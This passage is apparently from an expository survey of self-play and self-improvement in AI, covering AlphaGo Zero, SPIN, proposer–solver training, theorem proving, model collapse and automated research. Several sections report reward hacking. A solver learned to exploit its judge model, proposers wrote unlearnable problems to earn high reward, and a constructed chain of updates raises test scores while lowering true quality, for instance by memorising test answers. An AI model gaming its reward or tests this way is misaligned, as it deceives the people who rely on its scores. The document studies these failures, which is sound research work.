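Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but B's continuations turn out better, so the search visits B 1,200 times and A 400 times. Training then moves B's probability towards 75%, its share of the visits. The next search starts from this better network and can find even better moves.

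Search therefore drives the improvement by making the network play better than it does alone. At the end of the longest run, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Given that difference, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. DeepMind also trained a Go network on games between human experts, which predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did. The self-play program still beat this network within a day of training.

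The rules of Go determine exactly who won each finished game, and each game produces new positions using only computation. Because the game is symmetric, a copy of the player is an equally strong opponent. Each side wins about half the time however strong both become, so the results stay informative, whereas a fixed set of problems stops being informative once a model has mastered it.

Self-play leaves gaps in what a system learns, because positions that neither copy seeks out rarely occur in training. In 2022, researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a strong open-source Go system that learned by self-play. The program won over 97% of its games against KataGo by steering into such positions.

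### SPIN and the human data limit

Some methods called self-play have no game of this kind. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, in which a model learns to tell human answers from its own. In each round, the current model p_t writes an answer y′ to a prompt x for which the training data contain a human answer y. The new model p then minimises the average of

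−log σ( λ · log(p(y | x)/p_t(y | x)) − λ · log(p(y′ | x)/p_t(y′ | x)) )

This is the DPO loss with the human answer always in the place of the preferred one.

Chen and colleagues prove that the process is at its optimum only when the model's distribution equals that of the human data, p_data. (The proof assumes that some setting of the weights can match the data exactly.) If every round reaches its minimum, the update is

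p_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) · (p_data(y | x)/p_t(y | x))^(1/λ)

Suppose people give the right answer to a question 80% of the time and the model gives it 20% of the time. With λ = 2, successive rounds raise the model's share to 50%, 67%, 74% and 77%. The share approaches 80% but never exceeds it, so the finished model makes the human writers' mistakes as often as they do. AlphaGo Zero's training rewarded winning rather than playing like humans, so matching human play was not its target.

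In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2 over four rounds. The shrinking gains fit the theorem but are weak evidence for it, because the last two rounds used a fifth of the earlier learning rate and the last round used a λ of 5 instead of 0.1. Both changes would slow the model's improvement anyway. The "human" answers came from OpenAI's models, so the quality of those models' writing set the limit in this experiment.

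Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target limits how much the method can improve a model, and suggest using a target that changes during training to overcome this limit.

### Proposers and solvers

Language tasks have no natural opponent, so later systems create one. A proposer writes problems, a solver answers them, and training improves both. The proposer's reward has to keep the solver's success rate away from 0% and 100%, as symmetry between the players does in Go.

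Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model for both roles and Python as the verifier. Every problem consists of a program, an input and an output. If the program multiplies two numbers, the input is (37, 48) and the output is 1,776, the solver may have to do one of three things:

- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that produces the output, where (24, 74) is as good as (37, 48)
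- write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

The system runs each proposed program twice in Python and discards any that fail or give different outputs. The researchers started the loop with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer and a negative reward for a wrong or badly formatted one. If a share s of its tries succeed, the proposer earns

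1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

For two successes in eight tries, the reward is 0.75. For one success it is 0.875, so this formula seems to favor problems that are almost impossible. But a problem that is too hard usually yields no success at all. If the true success rate is p, the average reward over n tries is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight tries succeeds is higher than p by 0.07 when p is 1%. The difference peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%, and falls to 0.50 when p is 50%.

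Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the verifier and worked on mathematics problems in ordinary language. Their solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a share q of the answers agree with that label, the proposer earns

1 − 2 · |q − ½|

A problem earns the full reward of 1 when five of the solver's ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven agree, and nothing when all ten agree. A penalty lowers the reward for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The solver then trains only on problems where between three and seven answers agreed. This filter removes easy problems, but the labels on the remaining problems have limited support.

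*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to general instructions, with a reward model as the judge. The solver earns the judge's score, and the proposer earns the negative of the solver's average score. The game is zero-sum, as in Go, but the proposer can win by setting a task that nobody could do. After 1,500 training steps, one of its tasks was to create a programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters.

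The solver also learned to exploit the judge. With one reward model, it began answering most requests in Python code, even when code wasn't useful. Kuba and colleagues then had the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added this rating to both players' rewards. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely without breaking down, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model would keep improving.

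### Gains, peaks and declines

Absolute Zero raised the combined average on coding and mathematics benchmarks by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger two were still improving. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

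Self-play raised the general Qwen2.5-7B model to an average score of about 46.8, but the instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 46.7. Much of the gain may therefore come from making better use of knowledge the model already had, which ordinary fine-tuning also achieves. On Llama-3.1-8B, self-play gained 3.2 points, while reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics problems gained 4.5.

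R-Zero improved quickly and then stopped. The average mathematics scores of three Qwen3 models, with each round lasting 15 training steps, were:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The first round produced most of the gain in every case. Huang and colleagues conclude that the decline starts later in larger models, but the differences between later rounds are small. They give two averages for the 4B model after three rounds, 49.1 and 49.9, so changes of less than a point mean little.

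Problems from an untrained proposer raised the 8B model's average from 48.6 to 52.1. The full method, which also trains the proposer, raised it to 53.7.

Later systems improved for more rounds before peaking. *R-Diverse* (2026) encourages variety across rounds as well as within a batch, and reports improvement over five rounds. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses a record of the solver's weaknesses to choose new problems. Its average score rose to 72.3% in round five, then fell to 72.0% and 71.4%, while a version that posed problems freely peaked at 69.5% in round three.

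Self-play also works better when the proposer and solver both keep learning. In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions by searching, a solver trained against a fixed proposer improved on held-out questions and then got worse. Training both together was stable.

For open-ended instructions the gains were modest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model trained by Language Self-Play won 40.6% of comparisons against the original Llama-3.2-3B, and a model trained on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. The baseline is 33%, since a model compared with itself wins, ties and loses equally often. Self-play thus replaced the instructions with almost no loss in quality, but both methods relied on an already trained reward model.

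### Wrong labels and invalid problems

In systems without a verifier, the labels get worse as the problems get harder. When the proposer in *Learning What to Practice* posed problems freely, the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell from 83% in round one to 65% in round five. The record of weaknesses raised round-five accuracy to 72%. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, used labels computed by programs instead of majority votes, which would have mislabeled 52.5% of 7,420 questions.

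Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of problems matters more than the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs, as the proposer, and to predict their output, as the solver. They varied the data gate and the reward for each role. The gate admitted either only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or everything readable. The solver's reward came from either the true output or agreement among its own 16 answers. The proposer's reward used either the true output or the output that the proposer had claimed.

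They repeated the experiment in a small invented language in which every valid program has exactly one output. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Invented language, gate on | Invented language, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71 | 0.2 | 61 | 50 |
| True output | Agreement | 67 | 0.2 | 63 | 38 |
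| Claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 0.7 | 60 | 18 |
| Claimed output | True output | not run | 0.6 | not run | 58 |

The model started at about 14% in Python and 53% in the invented language. Every version learned with the gate on, even without access to the true answers, but every Python version collapsed with it off. Solvers rewarded for agreement settled on shared wrong answers. Solvers rewarded for giving the true output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, which left no stable answer to learn. The invented language rules out such programs, and solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting level there with the gate off.

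Letting a small share of invalid programs through the gate was also harmful. When the gate admitted 5% of them, accuracy on held-out problems barely changed, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Held-out accuracy was still 65% when the gate admitted 20% of invalid programs, but was only 0.4% when it admitted 40%.

According to Rad and colleagues' equation, training should improve the model as long as Youden's index is positive, and this gate's index was still 0.6 at the point of collapse. But the equation describes a fixed set of problems. In self-play, bad problems also change what the proposer writes next, so errors can lead to more errors.

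The claim that a strict gate is enough for stability is tentative, because the runs lasted at most 700 steps. Shafayat and colleagues used well-formed competition problems that would pass any validity check, yet their model still collapsed when they rewarded agreement for long enough. The runs with the strict gate may have stayed stable because program outputs are easier to agree on correctly.

The gated runs also plateaued. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly as the solver reused old ones, and stopped rising after about 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of proposals qualified for training. When Pu and colleagues loosened the gate after 150 strict steps to let in 5% of invalid programs, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict gate.

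### Valid problems that teach nothing

A problem can pass every check and still be useless for learning. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that self-play in Go and chess should reach superhuman level given enough computing power, but that the proposer–solver game is different because a sufficiently capable proposer can maximise its reward without the solver learning anything useful.

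For example, a program could scramble its input thoroughly and return the remainder after division by four. It always gives the same output for the same input, so it passes the Python check, but a solver that can't carry out the scrambling has to guess and is right 25% of the time. Under Absolute Zero's formula with eight tries, the proposer then earns 0.65 on average, almost exactly the highest average possible.

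Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, propose to measure what such problems lack. They use epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure, and estimate it by training a model on the proposer's problems:

Σ_i [ log(1/P_i(z_i)) − log(1/P_M(z_i)) ]

Here z_i is the i-th token of the training data, P_i is the model just before it trains on that token, and P_M is the finished model. The sum is large if tokens that were hard to predict at first became easy by the end. The scrambling program's answers contribute nothing unless the model memorises them, because the loss on each is 2 bits both before and after training. A program that returns its input unchanged contributes almost nothing either, because its answers are easy to predict from the start.

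In small experiments with Absolute Zero's three kinds of problem, stronger proposers produced more learnable information, and problems that required writing a program from examples contained the most. As solver size increased, solvers found more of this information up to a point and then less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to memorisation. Over successive rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated widely instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems came to follow a few patterns.

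Liu and colleagues recommend improving the proposer and verifier along with the solver, giving the model more parameters or reasoning time as it improves, and having it seek out new documents on which to base problems. The experiments don't test these proposals. They also acknowledge that the measure is limited, because a model can learn structure in data that doesn't help with the task.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) examined how the first examples given to a proposer affect the variety of its requests. They had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated the effective number of kinds. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced about 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. With a set of 175 existing instructions to guide it, the best method produced 29, more than the 20 in the set itself. A little outside material can therefore make practice problems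 much more varied, although variety alone doesn't make them worth solving.

Yu and colleagues describe how old problems become less useful as the solver improves. In a related setup that retrains a model on its own labels, a 7B model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds. Further rounds helped little or lowered the score.

Outside mathematics and code, errors by the judge also limit self-play. On 150 pairs in which one answer exploited length, formatting or tone, nine judge models picked the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time on average. With written scoring criteria, they picked it 64% to 84% of the time. Training would reward a solver for exploiting the remaining errors.

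### Formal theorem proving

Formal mathematics comes closest to the conditions of a board game. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a position is the list of statements still to be proved. A move is a command that simplifies a statement or splits it into parts, and the program wins when the list is empty. The checker determines whether a proof is valid as exactly as the rules of Go determine who won.

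DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) combined a language model with AlphaZero-style search. Since a proof has no opponent to set the difficulty, AlphaProof needed a supply of problems. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and training reinforced the proofs it found. Even a faulty translation could serve as practice, because it was still a precise statement to prove or disprove.

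For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of the problem and trained on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It spent up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six. People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand.

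Practice on related problems can also help in programming. *Test-Time Scaling with Weak Verifiers via Self-Play* reports that, without any verifier for the target problem, average accuracy rose by 35 percentage points on a selection of coding problems. The gains disappeared where the base model almost never produced a correct answer, so coverage still limited the method.

Other systems generate theorems as well as proofs. A conjecturer writes statements and a prover tries to prove them. In one such system, STP, the conjecturer learns to write statements that the current prover can only just prove. Unlike the players in Go, the two work together to widen what the prover can do.

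Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when this process can keep going. They treat theorems as points in an infinite network and draw a link between two theorems if every prover of the kind under study would have nearly the same success rate on both. In the simplest version, the conjecturer takes random steps along these links and the prover trains on the theorems it reaches. The main condition is that some constant κ satisfies

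κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

for every finite set A of theorems. |∂A| is the number of links that lead out of the set, and deg(A) is the total number of links at its members, with links inside the set counted twice. The condition means that a fixed share of the links always leads to something new.

The condition requires one fixed κ such that, for any finite set of points, the total number of links, counted at each point, is at most κ times the number leading out of the set. An endless square grid fails this condition because larger blocks require ever larger values of κ. A block of 100 by 100 points has a total of 40,000 links and 400 leading out, which already requires κ = 100. A tree in which every point has three links satisfies the condition with κ = 3, because a connected set of n points has a total of 3n links and n + 2 leading out. If the condition holds, along with assumptions about how well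 the prover generalises, Chen and Li prove that the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At 10% growth per round, for example, 50 rounds would multiply it by 117.

Nobody knows whether real mathematics satisfies the condition. A theorem that needs a new idea may have no link to anything the prover can already do, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover it.

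### Which theorems are worth proving

The number of theorems proved is also a poor measure of progress. "37 × 48 = 1,776" is a theorem, and so is every other correct multiplication. A proof checker can verify these statements, but it can't distinguish a fundamental result from a long and pointless one. In Go, the rules determine both who wins and which positions matter, because a position matters to the extent that it affects who wins.

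Chen and Li report that the conjecturer in Minimo, a system that learns from scratch, wrote longer and more complicated statements instead of deeper ones, and that STP needed hand-made filters to remove inelegant statements. To address this, they measure how many theorems lie within a few steps of something the prover can prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread out is better placed to learn more than the one whose theorems are close together. They design a conjecturer that favors this spread, which should reduce repetition, though unusual theorems can also be pointless.

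*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) adds a list of target theorems. Its conjecturer is given targets that the prover has not yet solved and writes related, easier problems. A third role, the guide, gives lower scores to problems that are messy, overly complex or inelegant. Because the guide is a language model, the conjecturer may learn to exploit its preferences, even though the proofs themselves are certain. The method also needs a supply of targets, and so far people have mostly chosen them, including the famous conjectures that AI systems proved in 2026.

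## Improvement with no outside information

In a closed loop, no new information from people, tools or the world enters after the start. The loop therefore has no outside check, unlike a self-play system in formal mathematics, where a proof checker tests the model's proofs independently. By the data-processing inequality, a closed loop can't learn facts that its initial contents don't imply. It could still get better at using what it has, or it could get worse.

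### Model collapse

Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which here means using the sample's own mean and variance. We then draw 100 numbers from the fit and repeat. A sample's variance around its own mean is on average slightly too small, so with n samples

E[σ²_{t+1}] = (1 − 1/n) · σ²_t

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round and is about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep a large variance raise this average, and in the median run only about 13% remains.

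The centre also drifts by a random amount with variance σ²_t/n each round, and after 100 rounds it is typically 0.8 original standard deviations from its starting point. The distribution therefore narrows around an increasingly wrong value. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the expected variance, but the median run still falls to 36%, and the drift then has no limit. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes this process as a random walk whose steps shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

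Rare content disappears first. A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from 90% of samples of size 100, and a model that copied such a sample exactly would never produce the phrase again. This loss of rare content is the first stage of model collapse, and quality declines afterward. Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, reports that they found it in both simple statistical models and language models.

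Sampling noise alone would be a minor problem at the scale of modern training. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds would remove only 0.01% of the expected variance. Errors that go in the same direction every round do more damage. *SIGMA* (2026) trained a language model repeatedly on a fixed budget of 1,000 short technical texts, some real and some generated by the previous model. When each generation started from the previous one's weights, the model's predictions became sharper and its samples less random. Whole kinds of text began to vanish from the generated data around generation 20.

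### Keeping old data and adding fresh data

The worked case discards each sample after one use. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses linear regression to compare this with keeping all the data. The error grows without limit if new data replace the old, but the model almost surely avoids collapse if each fit uses all the data so far. The latter finding strengthens a 2024 result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues about the average error.

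The difference comes from how far each new batch can move the fit. When there are k equal batches in the pool, the newest one moves the fit only 1/k as far as it would alone. If v is the error variance from fitting a single batch, the total after t rounds is

replacing: t · v

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) · v

After 100 rounds, this gives 100v for replacing the data and 1.63v for accumulating it, and the total for accumulating never exceeds (π²/6)v, or about 1.64v. Keeping the data therefore limits the damage, but the final model is still worse than one fitted only to the original batch.

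Accumulating data doesn't protect against a bias that recurs in every round. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on a loop that keeps all its data but samples at a temperature other than 1. At temperature 0.5, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 69–31 in the generated data. Each new batch shifts the accumulated data further towards the more common answer, until the model gives that answer nearly all its probability. High temperatures push the model towards a uniform distribution instead.

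Fresh human data can counter this pull. Marchi and colleagues describe the model's distribution θ over n possible outputs by

dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

where τ applies the temperature, θ₀ is the human distribution, μ is the ratio of human to synthetic data and ε is the training error. Earlier estimates of the necessary μ measured error by ordinary straight-line distance, which becomes uninformative when n is large. Two distributions spread evenly over different halves of a 50,000-word vocabulary have nothing in common, yet the distance between them is only 0.009. With a measure that stays large in such cases, Marchi and colleagues conclude that stability requires more human data than those estimates implied.

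Their theorem gives a sufficient amount of human data, but much less may be enough. Its conditions imply that μ must exceed 2n²/T, where T is the temperature. For a coin at temperature 1, this requires more than eight human tosses for every synthetic one. But τ(θ) equals θ at that temperature, so the equation reduces to μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε. Any positive μ therefore pulls the model back towards the human distribution, although a small μ leaves it more exposed to training error.

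The choice of data matters as well as the amount. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) selected 40,000 images to train an image model from a pool of original, synthetic and new real images. Selecting for variety produced a much better model than selecting at random. That model also beat the one trained on the original images alone, but the new real images were outside information.

### Schaul's conditions for unlimited learning

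Avoiding collapse only keeps a model from getting worse. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any skill if three conditions hold:

1. It receives feedback that is informative enough and stays aligned with the standard of an outside observer.
2. Its experience covers a broad enough range of situations.
3. It has enough capacity and computing power.

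The observer measures the agent's performance but can't influence its training. This is a position paper and offers no proof. Since the conditions require "sufficiently" informative feedback and "broad enough" coverage without saying how much is enough, it is hard to see what result could contradict the claim. The paper is more useful as a list of what can go wrong.

Schaul judges that no current training signal for language models meets the feedback condition in a closed system. Next-token prediction is grounded in real text, but it only loosely matches what users want and gives no guidance beyond the training data. Human preferences match what users want, but collecting them brings in information from outside the system. A reward model trained on past preferences can run inside the system, but the agent can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

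Mathematics is the most favorable case. Schaul imagines a closed system containing an agent, a proof checker and a collection of unproved statements, while an outside observer waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The agent earns a point for each statement it proves, and can add lemmas to a second collection. Over time it learns to break theorems into reusable parts, until its results include the proof. Schaul concedes that the example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because the feedback comes from the proof checker.

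Whether a model that learns from a proof checker is improving by itself depends on what we count as part of the model. The rules of a proof system are short and never change, so a copy of the checker can be built in from the start without adding outside information later. A language model could even apply the rules itself, though it would make mistakes that a checker would not. A checker can be built in for any task whose rules are complete at the outset, but not for medicine or physics, where only observation can settle some questions, or for writing, where quality depends on readers' judgment.

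Coverage is difficult even in mathematics. A correct checker doesn't ensure that the agent attempts the right statements, and proposers in self-play tend to settle into a few patterns. Schaul proposes having the agent play many narrow "language games", each with its own rules and scoring. Another critic would judge only which games are worth playing, and could wait to see their effects first. This critic also needs a signal, and Schaul leaves open whether something like the agent's rate of learning would be good enough. A language model alone can meet the feedback condition in some formal subjects, but nobody has shown that it can maintain coverage indefinitely.

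### Arguments that a closed loop must fail

Zenil originally argued that self-training must degenerate if the share of outside data in each round approaches zero. The proof assumed that each model fits a finite sample of its predecessor's raw output, with no selection of better outputs. Accumulating data across rounds is a counterexample to the general claim, because the original data's share of the pool approaches zero but the regression model does not collapse.

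Zenil withdrew the claim in a later revision. If α_s is the share of outside data in round s and every fit is exact, the model's remaining distance from the outside distribution after t rounds is its initial distance times

(1 − α₀) · (1 − α₁) · … · (1 − α_{t−1})

If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, both the share and the remaining distance fall to 1% after 99 rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the distance never falls below half its starting value. The distance approaches zero only if the sum of the shares grows without limit.

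The revision keeps a simpler argument, which also explains why self-distillation on plain samples doesn't improve a model. A model trained only to match its predecessor can at best copy it, so any improvement has to come from some other criterion. Zenil points out that in chess the rules supply one. In self-judging, the model supplies its own, so the argument doesn't rule out improvement by that method. That criterion can fail, however, as it did when models rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer to everything.

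Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, proposes a general account of how to prevent collapse. In each round, the system draws m samples, mixes them with a second distribution called the reservoir, and fits the next model to the mixture. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Without a reservoir, an exact fit to the samples has an entropy of at most log m. If the reservoir makes up a share λ of the mixture, entropy stays above

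λ · H(reservoir) − κ

where H is entropy and κ allows for fitting errors. Real data, a teacher model or human feedback can serve as the reservoir, but so can random tokens. Filling 10% of the mixture with random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 guarantees an entropy of about 1.1 (in natural units), and also fills the training data with nonsense. The theorem protects variety and says nothing about correctness.

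Chen tested the idea on distilgpt2, a small language model. With no real data, random sampling preserved some variety, but the model became much worse at predicting real text. Mixing in 10% real data largely prevented both the loss of variety and the decline in prediction. The theorem assumes that the slope of the entropy function changes at a bounded rate, which is doubtful for language models. For ordinary entropy, that rate is 1/p at an outcome of probability p, so it grows without limit as rare outcomes vanish. The entropy floor still holds when the model fits its training mixture exactly, because a mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of its parts' entropies.

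Results from computability theory apply to any program, however it learns. *The Computational Boundary of Inference* (Lu, 2026) considers the set of yes/no problems that programs can solve exactly, given a fixed source of answers A. If a program rewrites itself by a computable rule that uses only A, every version stays within that set, because one program with access to A can simulate the whole chain of rewrites. Without outside answers, therefore, no number of rewrites will produce a program that solves the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop.

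Software running on a digital computer largely satisfies these assumptions if it gets no new inputs, but the resulting limit is extremely loose. A program that lists all proofs in order of length will eventually find every theorem that its formal system can prove. By Lu's measure, a system that finds those proofs in seconds is no more capable than this program. Lu acknowledges that the result sets no numerical limit on practical improvement.

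A later version of Lu's work includes a more practical result, a lower bound on the number of answers a learner needs from a teacher. If there are 2^r possible rules and each answer is yes or no, a learner that always identifies the right rule needs at least r answers in the worst case. For about a million possible rules, that is 20 answers. Rewriting itself between questions can help the learner choose better ones, but it can't lower this minimum.

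In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision on an update can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. If such a gate existed, one could write a candidate program that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong. The result also holds for gates that use random numbers and err at most a third of the time.

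This proof assumes that candidates can run or predict the gate, and that no time-limited test can determine whether a candidate meets the standard of quality. The first assumption is partly realistic, because a trained model may learn to predict its grader. But a gate could still be useful if it accepted only updates that come with a proof of improvement. A system could make progress this way even if it missed many good changes.

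Guarantees are possible again if the gate runs every candidate on a fixed set of tests with a time limit, but they cover only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each step raises this score and lowers true quality. A model could do the same by memorising one more test answer in each round while losing skills that the tests don't measure.

### Experiments with closed loops

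In the simplest closed loop, a model tries to improve its own answer without any new information. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran 144 ten-round sequences with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. Half the sequences used only self-critique, and the other half included one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, at round three.

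DeVilling measured "informational change" by edit distance, the share of the text that changed between rounds. With self-critique alone, edit distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in rounds one and two to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. It fell by 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. In the sequences with an outside check, it rose from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 after it.

Edit distance is a poor measure of information, because a model that has found the right answer should also stop changing it. Accuracy is more informative. On arithmetic and code, it stayed level or fell slightly under self-critique, so the models were settling on errors as well as correct answers. The rise in edit distance after the check shows that the text changed more, as it would with any new material, but not necessarily that the answers improved. The decline in edit distance also varied between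 sequences, and only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 self-critique sequences reached a plateau by DeVilling's main criterion.

The survey by Chen and colleagues cites an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a study of literary translation with nine models, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less. Unaided revision seems to work best when the task includes explicit constraints that the model can check.

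These experiments left the models' weights unchanged, but *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studied a closed loop with training. It used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The model received puzzles without solutions, wrote eight answers to each and judged every answer 16 times. DPO then used answers with mostly favorable verdicts as preferred examples and those with mostly unfavorable verdicts as rejected ones.

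In a second version, the model also criticised and revised its answers, and trained on pairs in which a revision had turned an answer it judged wrong into one it judged right. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with labels based on the true solutions. Training puzzles had two or three people and test puzzles had two to eight. The accuracies of three Gemma 3 models, in percent, were:

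| | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| Own verdicts | 8.4 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Own verdicts with revision | 7.8 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| True solutions | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

The better closed loop produced 13% of the gain from training on true solutions for the smallest model, 72% for the middle one and 87% for the largest. The figures for the model's own verdicts come from the best of four thresholds for accepting an answer, and the other three made the smallest model worse. The near-tie at 12 billion parameters also overstates how well the closed loop did, because the model trained on true solutions did not get the extra revision rounds.

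Factors other than size also matter. Qwen2.5-7B, whose size is between those of the two larger Gemma models, rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own verdicts and to 30.6% with true solutions, so its own verdicts gave only 16% of the gain that true solutions did.

Qi and colleagues trace the smallest model's failure to its habit of rejecting correct answers. They gave the two smaller Gemma models 50 right and 50 wrong answers to judge. The 4B model accepted 26 right answers and 21 wrong ones, for a Youden's index of 0.10. The 1B model accepted 16 right and 15 wrong, for an index of 0.02. After one round of training on their own verdicts, the 4B model's index rose to 0.44 and the 1B model's to 0.14. With so few answers, the initial difference between the models could be chance, but the 4B model clearly became a better judge without seeing any true solutions.

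Revision also introduces new errors. In 100 cases, one round of revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 right ones wrong. The 1B model corrected and spoiled nearly equal numbers of answers.

More rounds helped a little. The 4B model reached 43.3% after a second round and 44.1% after a third. When the second round moved on to puzzles with four or five people, it reached 44.8%. But one round with true solutions, following the first closed-loop round, raised the model to 53.2%, so it could still learn much more from better labels.

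Over the three closed-loop rounds, pass@1 rose by 13.1 points, while pass@32 barely moved, from 78.0% to 78.8%.

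## Automated research

Automated research differs from a closed loop, which can only rework what it started with, because the system runs experiments and learns from results that its model could not have predicted. The research may improve an algorithm, the software around a model, a training recipe or a successor model. The model that does the research often keeps the same weights.

Some results are new facts about the world, such as how fast a program runs on a particular chip. Others follow logically from the program, so running it adds computation but, strictly speaking, no information. In both cases, the score comes from running the program and doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work.

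### Evolutionary program search

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, searches for programs as follows:

1. A person writes a simple starting program and a second program that scores candidates.
2. The system picks a few high-scoring programs from its database and puts them in a language model's prompt.
3. The model writes a new version.
4. The scorer runs the new version. The system discards it if it fails, and otherwise saves it with its score.
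5. The cycle repeats, and better programs gradually take over the prompts.

The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, on a grid where each coordinate has three possible values and lines wrap around at the edges. FunSearch's model wrote a short function that ranks the points, and fixed code then added points in that order, skipping any that would put three in a line. With eight coordinates, the best function produced a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

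Keeping partial improvements lets the search reach programs that the model would almost never write in one go. Suppose a good program needs five changes to the starting one, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in a given edit. All five would appear together about once in ten billion edits, but finding and keeping them one at a time takes about 500. This gets around the coverage limit only if each change raises the score by itself. If the score stays flat until all five are in place, the search still needs about ten billion edits.

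DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same loop to whole programs of up to several hundred lines, while FunSearch changes only a single function. AlphaEvolve runs quick tests on candidates first, and only those that pass go on to tests that can take hours. It needs only thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch, and does better with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from a larger one. Its results got worse when DeepMind removed the evolutionary step, shortened the prompts or used only a small model.

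### Results that fed back into AI development

Google has used several of AlphaEvolve's programs in its own computing and AI work:

- A rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.
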